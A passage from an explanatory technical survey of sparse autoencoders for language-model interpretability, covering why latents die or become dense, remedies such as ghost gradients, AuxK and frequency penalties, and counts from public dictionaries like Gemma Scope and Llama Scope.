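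A latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. ReLU's threshold is zero, so an offset in the data can kill at most about half of the latents at the start of training. With TopK, the threshold depends on the other latents' pre-activations, and the same offset can kill nearly all of the latents. In Google DeepMind's recipe, JumpReLU's threshold starts close to zero, so its latents behave much like ReLU latents until the threshold rises.

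A strong L1 penalty can kill latents even when the data are well centered. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a centered ReLU autoencoder started with no dead latents, but about 80% died during training under the strongest L1 penalty tested. This is more direct evidence of L1's role than the ultra-rare latents in early dictionaries, because centering had already ruled out the offset as a cause.

Adam can cause deaths in any of the designs. It divides each update by a running average of past gradient sizes, which shrinks towards zero while a latent is inactive. With Adam's usual settings, one gradient after a long inactive period moves a weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate over the following steps, compared with one learning rate per step under a steady gradient. A latent that has just started firing again can therefore overshoot and stop firing again. Simon and colleagues didn't test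 a remedy, but they cite work by Wang and colleagues, who substantially reduced such deaths with a version of Adam that updates these averages only when a latent gets a gradient.

Gao and colleagues start the bias at the geometric median, so if the experiment behind OpenAI's 90% figure used their standard setup, an initial offset can't be the main cause. They attribute the improvement to countermeasures, not to a change of activation function. Their ReLU and gated baselines, which had their own countermeasures, generally had no more dead latents than the TopK autoencoders. For language models, the choice of activation function seems to matter less than whether training includes an effective countermeasure.

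### Resampling and ghost gradients

Anthropic's 2023 recipe revives dead latents by resampling, which gives them new weights. At four points in training, the researchers measured the loss on 819,200 inputs and picked one for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss. They set the latent's decoder direction to that input, rescaled to length 1. They gave the encoder the same direction at a fifth of the typical length, a bias of zero and a fresh optimizer state. The latent therefore started out firing weakly on inputs like the chosen one, which the dictionary had reconstructed badly.

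Resampling can revive a latent however negative its pre-activation was, because it discards the old weights. But each round makes the loss jump, and resampling too often makes training diverge. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that very large autoencoders could easily end up with more than half of their latents dead despite resampling.

A large mean would probably also make the method fail. At γ = 15, any two inputs have a cosine similarity of about γ²/(1 + γ²), or 0.996, so the revived latents would be nearly identical unless the data were centered first. This follows from the geometry, but Simon and colleagues did not test it.

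Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a replacement. Resampling acts only at a few points, while ghost gradients act on dead latents at every step:

1. Compute the normal reconstruction and its error, x − x̂.
2. Run the autoencoder again using only latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens, with the exponential e^π in place of ReLU.
3. Scale the combined output of these latents to half the length of the error.
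4. Measure how badly this output matches the error, rescale the result to the size of the normal reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The exponential and its slope are always positive, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. Since the output is shorter than the error it has to match, training tends to raise the pre-activations. In Anthropic's first experiments, very few latents were dead at the end of training, and often none were. The second pass roughly doubled the compute required.

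A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had applied ghost gradients to every latent, dead or not, at the start of training. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a great deal on one-layer models, but early tests on larger ones showed little difference. In March, Anthropic reported that after bug fixes and other changes, several of its earlier training techniques no longer helped meaningfully. Neither resampling nor ghost gradients improved the loss of its April recipe.

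Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients partly reversed deaths caused by a strong L1 penalty, but not deaths caused by a large mean. They suspect the exponential is responsible for this failure. Its slope is 0.37 at a pre-activation of −1 and 0.000045 at −10, a ratio of about 8,100. The rescaling in step 3 multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so the latents furthest below zero still get almost none of the gradient.

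### AuxK and matched starting directions

AuxK, the extra loss term in OpenAI's recipe, makes dead latents reconstruct what the live ones missed. On each token, Gao and colleagues take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and add the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \in D} \pi_i(x)\,d_i$$

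where D is the selected set. Each of these latents gets a gradient towards a direction that would reduce the remaining error, although it had no place in the ordinary top k. The term increases the computing cost by only about 10%, because both reconstructions use the same encoder pass.

The other part of the remedy is to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. A short calculation suggests why this helps. When no other latent is active, adding a latent with strength a changes the squared error by a² − 2a d_i · x. If the two directions are unrelated, d_i · x is close to zero on average even when the latent fires, so firing raises the error by about a² and training reduces the latent's activation. If the directions match and a equals d_i · x, firing lowers the error by a².

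Gao and colleagues tested these measures on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32. They attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to using AuxK and matched directions together. With either measure or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell.

AuxK also worked well in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to the embeddings in a medical search system (vectors that each represent a whole text). With 64 active latents out of 9,216, AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. The uncertainty over the three training runs was ±116, so 38 is a rough figure, but the reduction is far larger than the uncertainty. Doubling the active latents to 128 without AuxK reduced the dead count to 1,296.

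AuxK's main weakness is that latents with negative pre-activations normally get no gradient from it, because implementations apply a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations and those below zero contribute nothing to ê. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, AuxK also didn't make the bias learn faster. It helped by keeping latents above zero while the threshold for entering the top k fell. This prevented nearly all the additional deaths up to γ = 20, but almost none at γ = 30. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 25% of latents were still dead at the end of training with AuxK.

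*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes a possible repair that replaces the ReLU in the auxiliary term with a leaky version, which has a nonzero slope below zero, and leaves the main TopK calculation unchanged. In a small artificial test, latents that had received no gradient with ReLU received one with the leaky version. The test doesn't measure how many latents recover in a full training run.

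Some latents also fail to stay alive after AuxK acts on them. In *SynthSAEBench*, BatchTopK dictionaries had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, despite the auxiliary loss. These latents did fire occasionally, but at intervals far longer than the window used to count a latent as dead. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to training settling into a poor solution. AuxK's rule may contribute, since a latent that fires once no longer counts as dead and stops receiving the extra gradient, even if its activations are still too small to be selected regularly.

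### The pre-act loss

The pre-act loss in Anthropic's 2025 JumpReLU recipe acts on every latent that is off, without waiting to classify it as dead. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{P} = \lambda_P \sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i(x))\,\|d_i\|_2$$

Anthropic's published formula uses the activation f_i, but the intended quantity must be the pre-activation π_i. Anthropic describes the term as giving a signal whenever a latent is inactive, and f_i can't do this because an inactive latent's activation is constant at zero and provides no gradient to its encoder.

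The term's slope with respect to π_i is −λ_P‖d_i‖ whenever the latent is below its threshold, no matter how far. Unlike AuxK with a ReLU, the term therefore gives a gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, and unlike a ghost gradient, this gradient doesn't shrink as the pre-activation falls. For a latent that is off on every token, the average update moves the encoder weights towards μ, which directly corrects a negative shift, and does so faster when the mean is larger. This should help on networks with a high γ, although Anthropic reports no test on one.

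The pre-act loss raises a latent's pre-activation whether or not firing would improve the reconstruction, so its coefficient λ_P has to be very small. Anthropic uses 3 × 10⁻⁶. At Anthropic's default settings, the loss's upward push on a latent when it is silent outweighs the sparsity penalty's downward push when it fires weakly only if the latent fires less than about once in 20 million tokens, so the loss has little effect on latents that already fire regularly.

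Anthropic found the term extremely helpful in reducing dead latents, but gave no counts. The recipe sets the starting biases so that every latent fires equally often, and Simon and colleagues point out that this also implicitly corrects for the mean. A latent with a negative shift gets a higher bias and one with a positive shift gets a lower bias, so neither starts out dead or always on.

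## Dead and dense latents counted side by side

The counts so far come from experiments with different networks, dictionary widths and test windows, so we can't tell from them which design has more dead or dense latents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al., July 2024) has the most direct comparison, between gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B. It includes neither BatchTopK, which appeared the same month, nor ReLU with an L1 penalty. Later public collections of autoencoders add some figures, but most include little information about how often latents fire.

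### Three designs on one language model

Every dictionary in the comparison had 131,072 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens, long enough for training to converge. The researchers used activations from the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. They trained each design at several levels of sparsity. The TopK autoencoders used the AuxK loss, and the two gated versions described earlier used either the ordinary or the weighted L1 penalty.

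Firing frequencies were measured on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 10.2 million tokens. In the residual stream, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently had more dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, than gated ones did. The share of dense latents fell almost to zero in the sparsest dictionaries, which also had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU had about as many dense latents as TopK, or fewer, at all three layers.

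The ranking can change when latents count as frequent if they fire more than 1% of the time. At that cut-off, Gated autoencoders had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more among the dictionaries that reconstructed best.

One likely reason is that the researchers compared the designs at equal fidelity, measured by the rise in the language model's loss, rather than at equal L0. Gated autoencoders need more active latents than JumpReLU ones to reach the same fidelity, so their firing frequencies add up to a larger total. Suppose a JumpReLU dictionary needs an L0 of 60 and a gated one needs 80. If the extra 20 came entirely from latents that each fire on 2% of tokens, the gated dictionary would have 1,000 more latents that fire on over 1% of tokens, but the same number that fire on over 10%.

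This makes the result at 10% more striking, because the gated dictionaries had fewer dense latents despite a larger total. Matching the designs on L0 would probably widen that gap, since the number of dense latents falls as L0 falls. *SynthSAEBench* matches L0 with a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the autoencoder reaches a chosen value.

### How much of L0 the dense latents could use

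Even in the dictionaries with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, or fewer than 79 latents in a dictionary of 131,072. L0 was below 100 in these dictionaries, so 100 can serve as a round figure for the average number of latents active per token.

At the 10% cut-off, 79 latents would use about 8 of the 100, like the eighty in the earlier example. They would use more if they fired more often, and Sun and colleagues give 10% to 50% as the range in which dense latents fire. With frequencies spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the mean is

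$$\frac{0.5 - 0.1}{\ln(0.5/0.1)} \approx 0.25$$

and 79 latents would use about 20 of the 100. About a fifth of the latents active on a typical token would then come from less than a thousandth of the dictionary. This is a rough upper estimate, because 0.06% is a ceiling and most of the dictionaries were below it.

L0 also limits how many latents can be dense at all. Since it is the sum of all the frequencies, the number of latents above a frequency q can't exceed L0/q:

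$$N(p_i > q) \;<\; \frac{L0}{q}$$

With an L0 of 100, fewer than 1,000 latents, or 0.76% of this dictionary, can fire on more than 10% of tokens. The highest share measured among the three designs was about a twelfth of that limit.

The dense latents in these TopK dictionaries also can't be the dense solutions that OpenAI found at large k. Those appeared when k was about a third or more of the activation's dimension, whereas k here was under 3% of the 3,584 dimensions.

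### Dead latents in the same dictionaries

A latent is counted as dead here if it fired at most once in the 10.2 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 5 million tokens would have about a 40% chance of being counted as dead if its firings were independent, so the dead group can include a few latents that do fire, but very rarely.

TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries both had few dead latents at every level of sparsity, without any resampling. But the TopK dictionaries were trained with an auxiliary loss, AuxK, and the JumpReLU dictionaries were not, so the result doesn't show that the two activation functions produce dead latents equally often. The JumpReLU dictionaries show that dead latents can be rare on a language model without an auxiliary loss, even though 41.2% of latents died in the cross-layer transcoder described earlier.

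The counts of dense latents also compare complete training recipes, so they don't isolate the effect of the activation function. The experiment fixed the language model, the layers, the width, the number of training tokens and the text used for counting. But the sparsity penalty, the treatment of dead latents and the method for learning when latents fire all changed together. No one has published the same counts with these elements changed one at a time.

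It also covers only one language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results for reconstruction and interpretability, but they don't say whether firing frequencies were similar too.

### Why the interpretability ratings missed dense latents

The researchers also asked whether one design had more interpretable latents than another. Five people rated one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, without knowing which design it came from. They looked at examples from the latent's whole range of activations and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it mostly represented one thing. The answers were similar for all three designs.

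Each design received 135 of the 405 ratings. If about half the answers were "yes", a difference of up to 12 percentage points between two designs could easily be due to chance. The study can therefore rule out a large difference in interpretability, but not a modest one.

The rating study also provides almost no evidence about dense latents. The raters saw 405 randomly chosen latents, and fewer than 0.06% of the latents in each dictionary were dense. The expected number of dense latents in the sample was therefore below 0.25, so the raters most likely saw none.

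An automated test used a much larger sample of 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries. For each latent, Google's model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation from sequences that activate it, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token of those same sequences. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated autoencoders, and slightly higher again for TopK, but these differences were much smaller than the variation within each design. A JumpReLU autoencoder with random weights scored much worse, though clearly above zero.

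Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a more troubling case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own concepts.

Sampling more latents doesn't make the mean score reflect dense latents either. A sample of 1,000 from one dictionary would contain fewer than 0.6 dense latents on average, so the mean would barely fall even if they all scored zero.

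Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that high-frequency JumpReLU latents were less interpretable than the rest, though the difference was smaller in sparser dictionaries.

A month earlier, in the June 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly at Anthropic had compared TopK and gated autoencoders with standard ReLU ones. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, TopK had more high-frequency latents than the gated design, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret when L0 was high. Typical latents from the two designs were about equally interpretable. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes in *Circuits Updates* as preliminary. Still, two teams working separately found the same difference between TopK and gated autoencoders, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Gemma 2 9B or to Google's training code.

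### Five public collections

Most researchers download sparse autoencoders from one of the large public collections instead of training their own, so how often the latents in those collections fire affects much later work. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) was the first to cover every layer of a large model, with more than 400 autoencoders in its main release. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) followed with 256 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covered the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

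Two collections of sparse autoencoders from 2026 cover Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models, nearly all of them base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced Qwen3-Instruct SAE, which covers instruction-tuned models.

| Collection | Activation function | What controls L0 | Width | L0 |
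|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | JumpReLU | L0 penalty | 16,000 to 1 million | Several levels |
| Llama Scope | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | k, then one shared threshold | 32,000 or 128,000 | 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | JumpReLU | Squared distance from a target L0, plus a penalty on frequent latents | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | TopK | k | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | JumpReLU | L0 penalty with a target | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 |

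All five collections use either TopK or JumpReLU. None uses the gated design, which had the fewest dense latents in the July 2024 comparison. The collections differ in language model, training text and width as well as in activation function, so differences in their firing frequencies can't be attributed to the activation function alone.

### Dead latents in the public collections

He and colleagues left out AuxK because dead latents were rarely a problem in their autoencoders. But with k fixed at 50 from the start, some latents first fired only halfway through training. They therefore started k at 4,096, the dimension of the activations, and lowered it to 50 over the first tenth of training. In their narrower dictionaries, which have 32,768 latents, the average latent then fires on one token in eight at the start, so nearly all latents get a chance to learn.

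He et al. aimed for about 10% of latents to be inactive, meaning that they did not fire once in 100,000 tokens, a hundredth of the usual 10-million-token window. They acknowledge that the inactive group contains ultra-rare latents as well as training failures, and expect a higher share in wider dictionaries.

Rarity alone could account for many of the latents counted as dead. Suppose that firing frequencies follow the bell curve used earlier, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten on a logarithmic axis, and that firings are independent. With an L0 of 50, about 13% of latents in a dictionary of 32,768 would not fire in 100,000 tokens just because they are rare. In a dictionary of 131,072, about 28% would not. A dictionary with no truly dead latents could therefore meet or miss the 10% target.

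In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon and colleagues also tested for dead latents on 100,000 held-out examples, but they checked that the share of dead latents had stopped falling by that point. Their check doesn't show that 100,000 examples are enough for Llama Scope. The average latent fires about 20 times as often in a dictionary of 8,192 latents with an L0 of 64 as in one of 131,072 with an L0 of 50, so a short window misses far fewer live latents in the smaller dictionary.

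For Qwen-Scope, the Qwen Team added AuxK at OpenAI's usual weight of 1/32 and found a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its dictionaries. It also removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data, which came mostly from the first token of a sequence in two of the models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The team used both measures throughout, so the result doesn't separate AuxK's effect from the filter's.

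The JumpReLU collections provide less evidence. McDougall and colleagues evaluate firing frequencies in Gemma Scope 2 but don't report how many latents are dead, and the Qwen3-Instruct SAE paper gives no dead-latent figures. Both collections use training methods that should help prevent dead latents. Gemma Scope 2 initializes its encoder directions to match its decoder directions, and Qwen3-Instruct SAE raises its penalty gradually over the first 41 million tokens, nearly the same schedule as in Google DeepMind's original recipe.

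### Dense latents in the public collections

Llama Scope also set a target for dense latents, that fewer than 2% of latents should fire on more than 10% of tokens. But an autoencoder with an L0 of 50 meets this target automatically, even if all of its activations come from dense latents. By the inequality above, fewer than 500 latents can exceed 10%, which is 1.5% of the latents in the narrower dictionaries and 0.4% in the wider ones.

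The paper's histograms are more informative. They cover TopK dictionaries at three layers and show that latents in the wider ones fire less often, as they must on average when four times as many share the same k. He et al. did not plot ReLU dictionaries alongside them. They report that TopK reduced L0 from about 150 to 50 while matching or improving on ReLU's reconstruction. This lowers the mean firing frequency in the narrower dictionaries from 0.46% to 0.15%, but doesn't show how the remaining firings are distributed among latents.

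OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 768 latents from the ReLU and TopK dictionaries for how consistent their 20 strongest contexts were. Its ratings did not differ significantly between the two designs. Because the test used only those contexts, a dense latent could score well if they shared a clear theme, even if most of its firings did not.

Because Llama Scope replaces TopK with a fixed threshold after training, its L0 can drift from k. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, Llama Scope reports an L0 of 55 instead of 50, so the average latent fired 10% more often.

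The July 2024 comparison is the closest guide to Gemma Scope, whose JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B use the same L0 penalty, starting threshold and window width. Those with 131,072 latents were also trained on 8 billion tokens. The ceiling of 0.06% shouldn't be applied to other widths, because the same 79 dense latents would make up 0.48% of a dictionary of 16,384, eight times the share, while contributing just as much to L0. A count of dense latents, or the sum of their frequencies, is easier to compare across widths than a percentage. Sun and colleagues later examined what the dense latents in Gemma Scope respond to.

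Gemma Scope 2 has the clearest result on dense latents. McDougall and colleagues penalized latents that fire often, then measured how often latents fired on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about five times as much text as in the 2024 comparison. With an aggressive version of the penalty, no latent in the residual-stream dictionaries fired on more than 10% of tokens, so dense latents can be avoided with JumpReLU.

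The result doesn't show what is lost by removing dense latents. The collection also used different language models, a different L0 penalty and Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. A comparison with the original Gemma Scope would mix the effects of all these changes. The 10% cut-off is also arbitrary, since ten latents that are active 9% of the time contribute as much to L0 as nine that are active 10% of the time.

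McDougall and colleagues found that in dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, latents that fire more often were still slightly less interpretable. They tested this by having a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to pick out the sequences on which the latent fires. If these dictionaries also had no latents that fire more than 10% of the time, interpretability starts to decline well below the usual cut-off for dense latents.

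The missing frequency data matters most for Qwen3-Instruct SAE. In its least sparse dictionaries, which have 16,384 latents and an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on about 1% of tokens, and up to 1,600 latents could be dense. The researchers used dictionaries from the collection to find one latent in Qwen3-1.7B and one in Qwen3-4B that make these models refuse requests. They kept every latent that fired on at least five tokens of a short refusal, then tested each one. With a 14-token refusal, a latent that fires on each token independently with 50% probability would pass this filter about 91% of the time, whatever it represents. Testing may remove such latents, but without published frequencies a reader can't tell whether the two chosen latents are specific to refusals or on most of the time.

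### Counts for the five designs

The table below includes counts from earlier experiments because no single experiment covers all five designs. Only the gated, TopK and JumpReLU entries in the last column come from a shared test. The dead-latent figures were measured on different networks over different windows, and show how widely each design can vary.

| Design | Dead latents | Latents above 10% |
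|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Under 1% in Anthropic's April 2024 experiments; 2% to 65% on Claude 3 Sonnet, rising with width | Not in the Gemma 2 9B comparison |
| Gated | Under 4% in most runs at one site in Gemma 7B; 93% to 97% at another | Fewest of the three designs compared |
| TopK | Few on Gemma 2 9B with AuxK; 7% in OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4; up to 90% without countermeasures | More than gated, but under 0.06% |
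| BatchTopK | About 1% to 5% on artificial data | Not in the Gemma 2 9B comparison |
| JumpReLU | Few on Gemma 2 9B; under 0.1% on artificial data; 41% in a cross-layer transcoder | As many as TopK or fewer; none in Gemma Scope 2 with an aggressive frequency penalty |

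## Why controlling L0 permits always-on latents

TopK and JumpReLU control L0 in different ways, yet both produced more dense latents than the gated design on Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues attribute this to both methods controlling only the average firing frequency across latents, which can stay the same while individual frequencies spread far apart. They also tested a change to JumpReLU's penalty that penalizes firing more heavily in latents that already fire often. This largely eliminated the dense latents, but it is less clear whether it improved the dictionaries.

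### Two dictionaries with the same penalty

Because L0 is the sum of all the firing frequencies, JumpReLU's average penalty over a batch of tokens is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}_i = \lambda M \bar{p}$$

where p̂_i is the share of the batch's tokens on which latent i fires, and p̄ is the mean of these shares. The penalty is proportional to the mean of the frequency histogram and doesn't depend on its spread.

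Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents can both have an L0 of 100 but very different firing frequencies. In the first, every latent fires on 0.076% of tokens. In the second, 80 latents each fire on half of all tokens, so they account for 40 of the 100 latents active on an average token. The remaining 130,992 account for the other 60, so each fires on about 0.046% of tokens if they fire equally often. The L0 penalty is 100λ for both dictionaries, but the standard deviation of the firing frequencies is zero in the first and 1.2 percentage points, or 16 times the mean, in the second.

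Because the penalties are equal, the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error has the lower loss. If the 80 dense latents reduce the error by more than the same number of firings spread over other latents would, training favors the uneven dictionary. Dense latents form because something in the activations makes them useful, not because the L0 penalty creates them. But the penalty adds no more to the loss each time a dense latent fires than it does when a latent that fires once in a million tokens does.

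Fixing k has the same effect. The frequencies in a TopK dictionary must add up to k, so their mean is k/M. Both dictionaries can satisfy k = 100, as long as the uneven one activates exactly 40 of its dense latents and 60 of the others on every input. BatchTopK is less strict because it only requires an average of 100 active latents per input across a batch.

### A penalty that grows with frequency

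JumpReLU's penalty doesn't have to be L0. The straight-through estimator gives an approximate gradient for how often each latent fires, so researchers can penalize other functions of the frequencies as well. Smith and colleagues kept the L0 penalty and added a term proportional to the mean squared frequency. If p₀ is the frequency at which the two terms are equal for a latent, the result is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}_i\left(1 + \frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_0}\right)$$

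This is called the quadratic-frequency penalty. It is almost identical to the L0 penalty for latents that fire much less often than p₀, but the squared term dominates for latents that fire much more often than p₀.

With p₀ = 0.1, the squared frequencies in the even dictionary add up to 0.076, so the penalty rises from 100λ to about 101λ. In the uneven dictionary, the 80 dense latents contribute 80 × 0.5² = 20 to the sum. Dividing this by p₀ gives 200, so the penalty rises from 100λ to about 300λ.

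What matters for training is the cost of one additional firing, which is the slope of the penalty with respect to a latent's frequency:

$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{2\hat{p}_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The table below gives this penalty as a multiple of λ. It also includes a simpler alternative the researchers considered, which penalizes only the squared frequencies. The alternative's coefficient is set here so that a latent of average frequency is penalized by λ per firing.

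| Firing frequency | L0 penalty | Squared frequency only | Quadratic-frequency, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.013 | 1.0002 |
| 0.076% (the mean) | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 1 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1 | 131 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 655 | 11 |

The purely squared penalty has the advantage that nobody has to choose p₀. But it would remove rare latents along with dense ones, as this identity shows:

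$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^2 = M\left(\bar{p}^{\,2} + \text{Var}(p)\right)$$

If the mean frequency stays the same, lowering the squared penalty means lowering the variance, so training would pull frequencies towards the mean from both sides.

Rare latents would fire more often because the penalty for each firing would be almost zero. In the one-dimensional case used earlier, a latent should fire when the square of the signal exceeds the penalty for firing. With λ = 0.5, the signal must exceed about 0.71 for a latent of average frequency, but only 0.08 for one that fires on 0.001% of tokens. A latent for a rare name would start to fire on very weak signals, most of which may have nothing to do with the name. Under the quadratic-frequency penalty, the penalty for each firing is at least λ, so rare latents can stay rare.

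Frequency estimates from one batch are noisy, but the noise hardly affects the rare latents. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent with a frequency of 0.001% usually doesn't fire. If it fires once, its estimated frequency is 0.024%, which is so far below p₀ that the squared term adds only 0.24% to its penalty.

As in DeepMind's original recipe, the penalty trains only the thresholds. The always-on latent described earlier, with a pre-activation close to 10 on nearly every token, would therefore still get no gradient from the penalty, however large the penalty became. But a latent that fires on 30% of tokens must often have its pre-activation cross the threshold, so the larger penalty can raise that threshold. This probably explains how the method could work on most dense latents without training their encoder weights directly.

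### What it cost to remove them

The experiment used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents from scratch on instruction-tuning data. They tried two values of p₀ to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, and compared the results with ordinary JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders.

The penalty suppressed the dense end of the histogram without noticeably changing the shape of the rest, particularly at one of the two values of p₀. But a fairly large shift could be hard to see on a logarithmic histogram. Suppose the 80 dense latents in the uneven dictionary fired 5% of the time instead of 50%. They would account for 4 of the 100 active latents instead of 40, so to keep L0 at 100, the others would have to account for 96 instead of 60. Each of the others would fire 60% more often, but the main hump would move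 by only a fifth of the distance between 1% and 10% on the axis.

Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary L0 penalty at the same L0. Some loss was likely, because the ordinary penalty directly minimizes L0, which this comparison holds fixed. The new dictionaries still compared favourably with TopK and gated dictionaries.

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU in 2024, they suggested that gated autoencoders might already be near the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction available without dense latents. If so, removing JumpReLU's dense latents should also have removed its advantage. With the new penalty, JumpReLU lost its dense latents but kept its advantage. The penalty's reconstruction results come from only one layer of one model, however, so the suggestion could still hold elsewhere.

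One member of the team guessed that JumpReLU would lose its dense latents if it had an L1 penalty instead of L0, because gated autoencoders are roughly equivalent to JumpReLU ones trained with L1. The team hadn't checked this, but it had found that the L1 version reconstructed worse than the L0 version at the same sparsity. As far as that researcher could remember, the L1 version was not much better than a gated autoencoder.

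The guess is plausible, but L1 penalizes dense latents more per firing only if they are also stronger than the rest. If all latents have the same mean strength, the L1 penalty is the same for the even and uneven dictionaries. *High-Dimensional Probability Estimation with Deep Density Models* (2013) criticized L1-type penalties because they can't distinguish a network whose units take turns across examples from one in which a fixed set is active on every example and the others never are. It proposed choosing a target distribution with a peak at zero and penalizing the difference between that and the actual distribution of activations across examples.

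### Interpretability scores weighted by frequency

Smith and colleagues also tested whether removing dense latents made the dictionaries easier to understand. As in the earlier automated tests, a language model explained each latent, then used the explanation to estimate the latent's highest activation in each sequence of a new set. The latent's score, s_i, is the rank correlation between the estimated and true values.

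The usual summary is the plain average of these scores, in which every latent counts equally. The frequency-weighted average counts each latent in proportion to how often it fires:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{L0}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,s_i$$

The weighted average is the expected score of a firing chosen at random. Suppose that the 80 dense latents in the uneven dictionary score zero and all the others score 0.8. The plain average is 0.7995, almost the same as it would be without the dense latents. The weighted average is 0.48, because the dense latents produce 40% of all firings.

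Weighting also affects how to choose the latents to test. A uniform sample would contain so few dense latents that the weighted average would vary widely between samples. Drawing latents in proportion to their firing frequency avoids this, because about 400 of 1,000 draws would come from the dense group.

In the experiment, the plain averages showed no clear pattern, though gated and TopK dictionaries scored slightly higher than the JumpReLU versions at a given sparsity. The weighted averages differed more. They fell as L0 rose for nearly all dictionaries, and the quadratic-frequency version of JumpReLU tended to score better than the ordinary one. Gated autoencoders seemed to have the best weighted scores at low L0.

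Once L0 was high enough, the weighted scores of the quadratic-frequency dictionaries unexpectedly rose as more latents became active. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this and did not investigate further. Removing dense latents would not by itself make scores rise, because it only takes away one reason for them to fall.

Part of the answer may be that latents mix concepts that tend to occur together when L0 is too low, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue. They also cite other work in which low-L0 dictionaries did worse on practical tasks. Raising L0 could then make ordinary latents clearer, but in the other designs, a growing group of dense latents might hide this improvement. This explanation fits the results, but it's only a conjecture.

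The test may also be harder for dense latents. A latent that fires on half of all tokens is active somewhere in almost any sequence, so the explanation has to predict how strong its highest activation will be. An explanation of a sparse latent can get much of its score by predicting whether the latent fires. A low score therefore shows that the language model's explanation failed, which could happen even if the latent represents something real. The quadratic-frequency dictionaries still contained some frequent latents with good scores at every level of sparsity.

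### Splitting a dense latent into pieces

Smith and colleagues worry that the penalty might simply split a dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret, and they note that gated autoencoders may do this too.

Such splitting does lower the penalty. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 3λ to the loss. Six latents that each cover a different sixth of those tokens would each fire on 8.3% of all tokens and together add only 0.92λ. L0 would stay the same, and all six would be below the 10% cut-off. If the six had nearly the same decoder direction as the original, reconstruction would be only slightly worse. The small drop in reconstruction quality in the experiment is therefore what we would expect from splitting, although the drop would also be small if the dense latents had been easy to replace.

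The weighted scores offer some evidence that the penalty did more than split latents into equally obscure pieces. If all six pieces scored as badly as the original latent, they would carry the same total weight and the weighted average wouldn't change. The plain average could not detect this. The weighted scores tended to be higher than those of ordinary JumpReLU.

A subtler form of splitting could also raise the scores. The six pieces need different encoder directions to fire on different tokens, so each might combine the dense signal with a topic. One piece might fire mainly on legal text, for example, and another on computer code. The explanation "legal text" would be easy to write and would predict fairly well when the first piece fires, but it would leave out the signal that all six share. One could check for this by looking for groups of latents whose decoder directions are nearly parallel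 to that of a dense latent in an ordinary dictionary. Smith and colleagues report no such comparison, and they did not test the new dictionaries on practical tasks such as steering a model or detecting concepts with probes.

### Frequency penalties in other dictionaries

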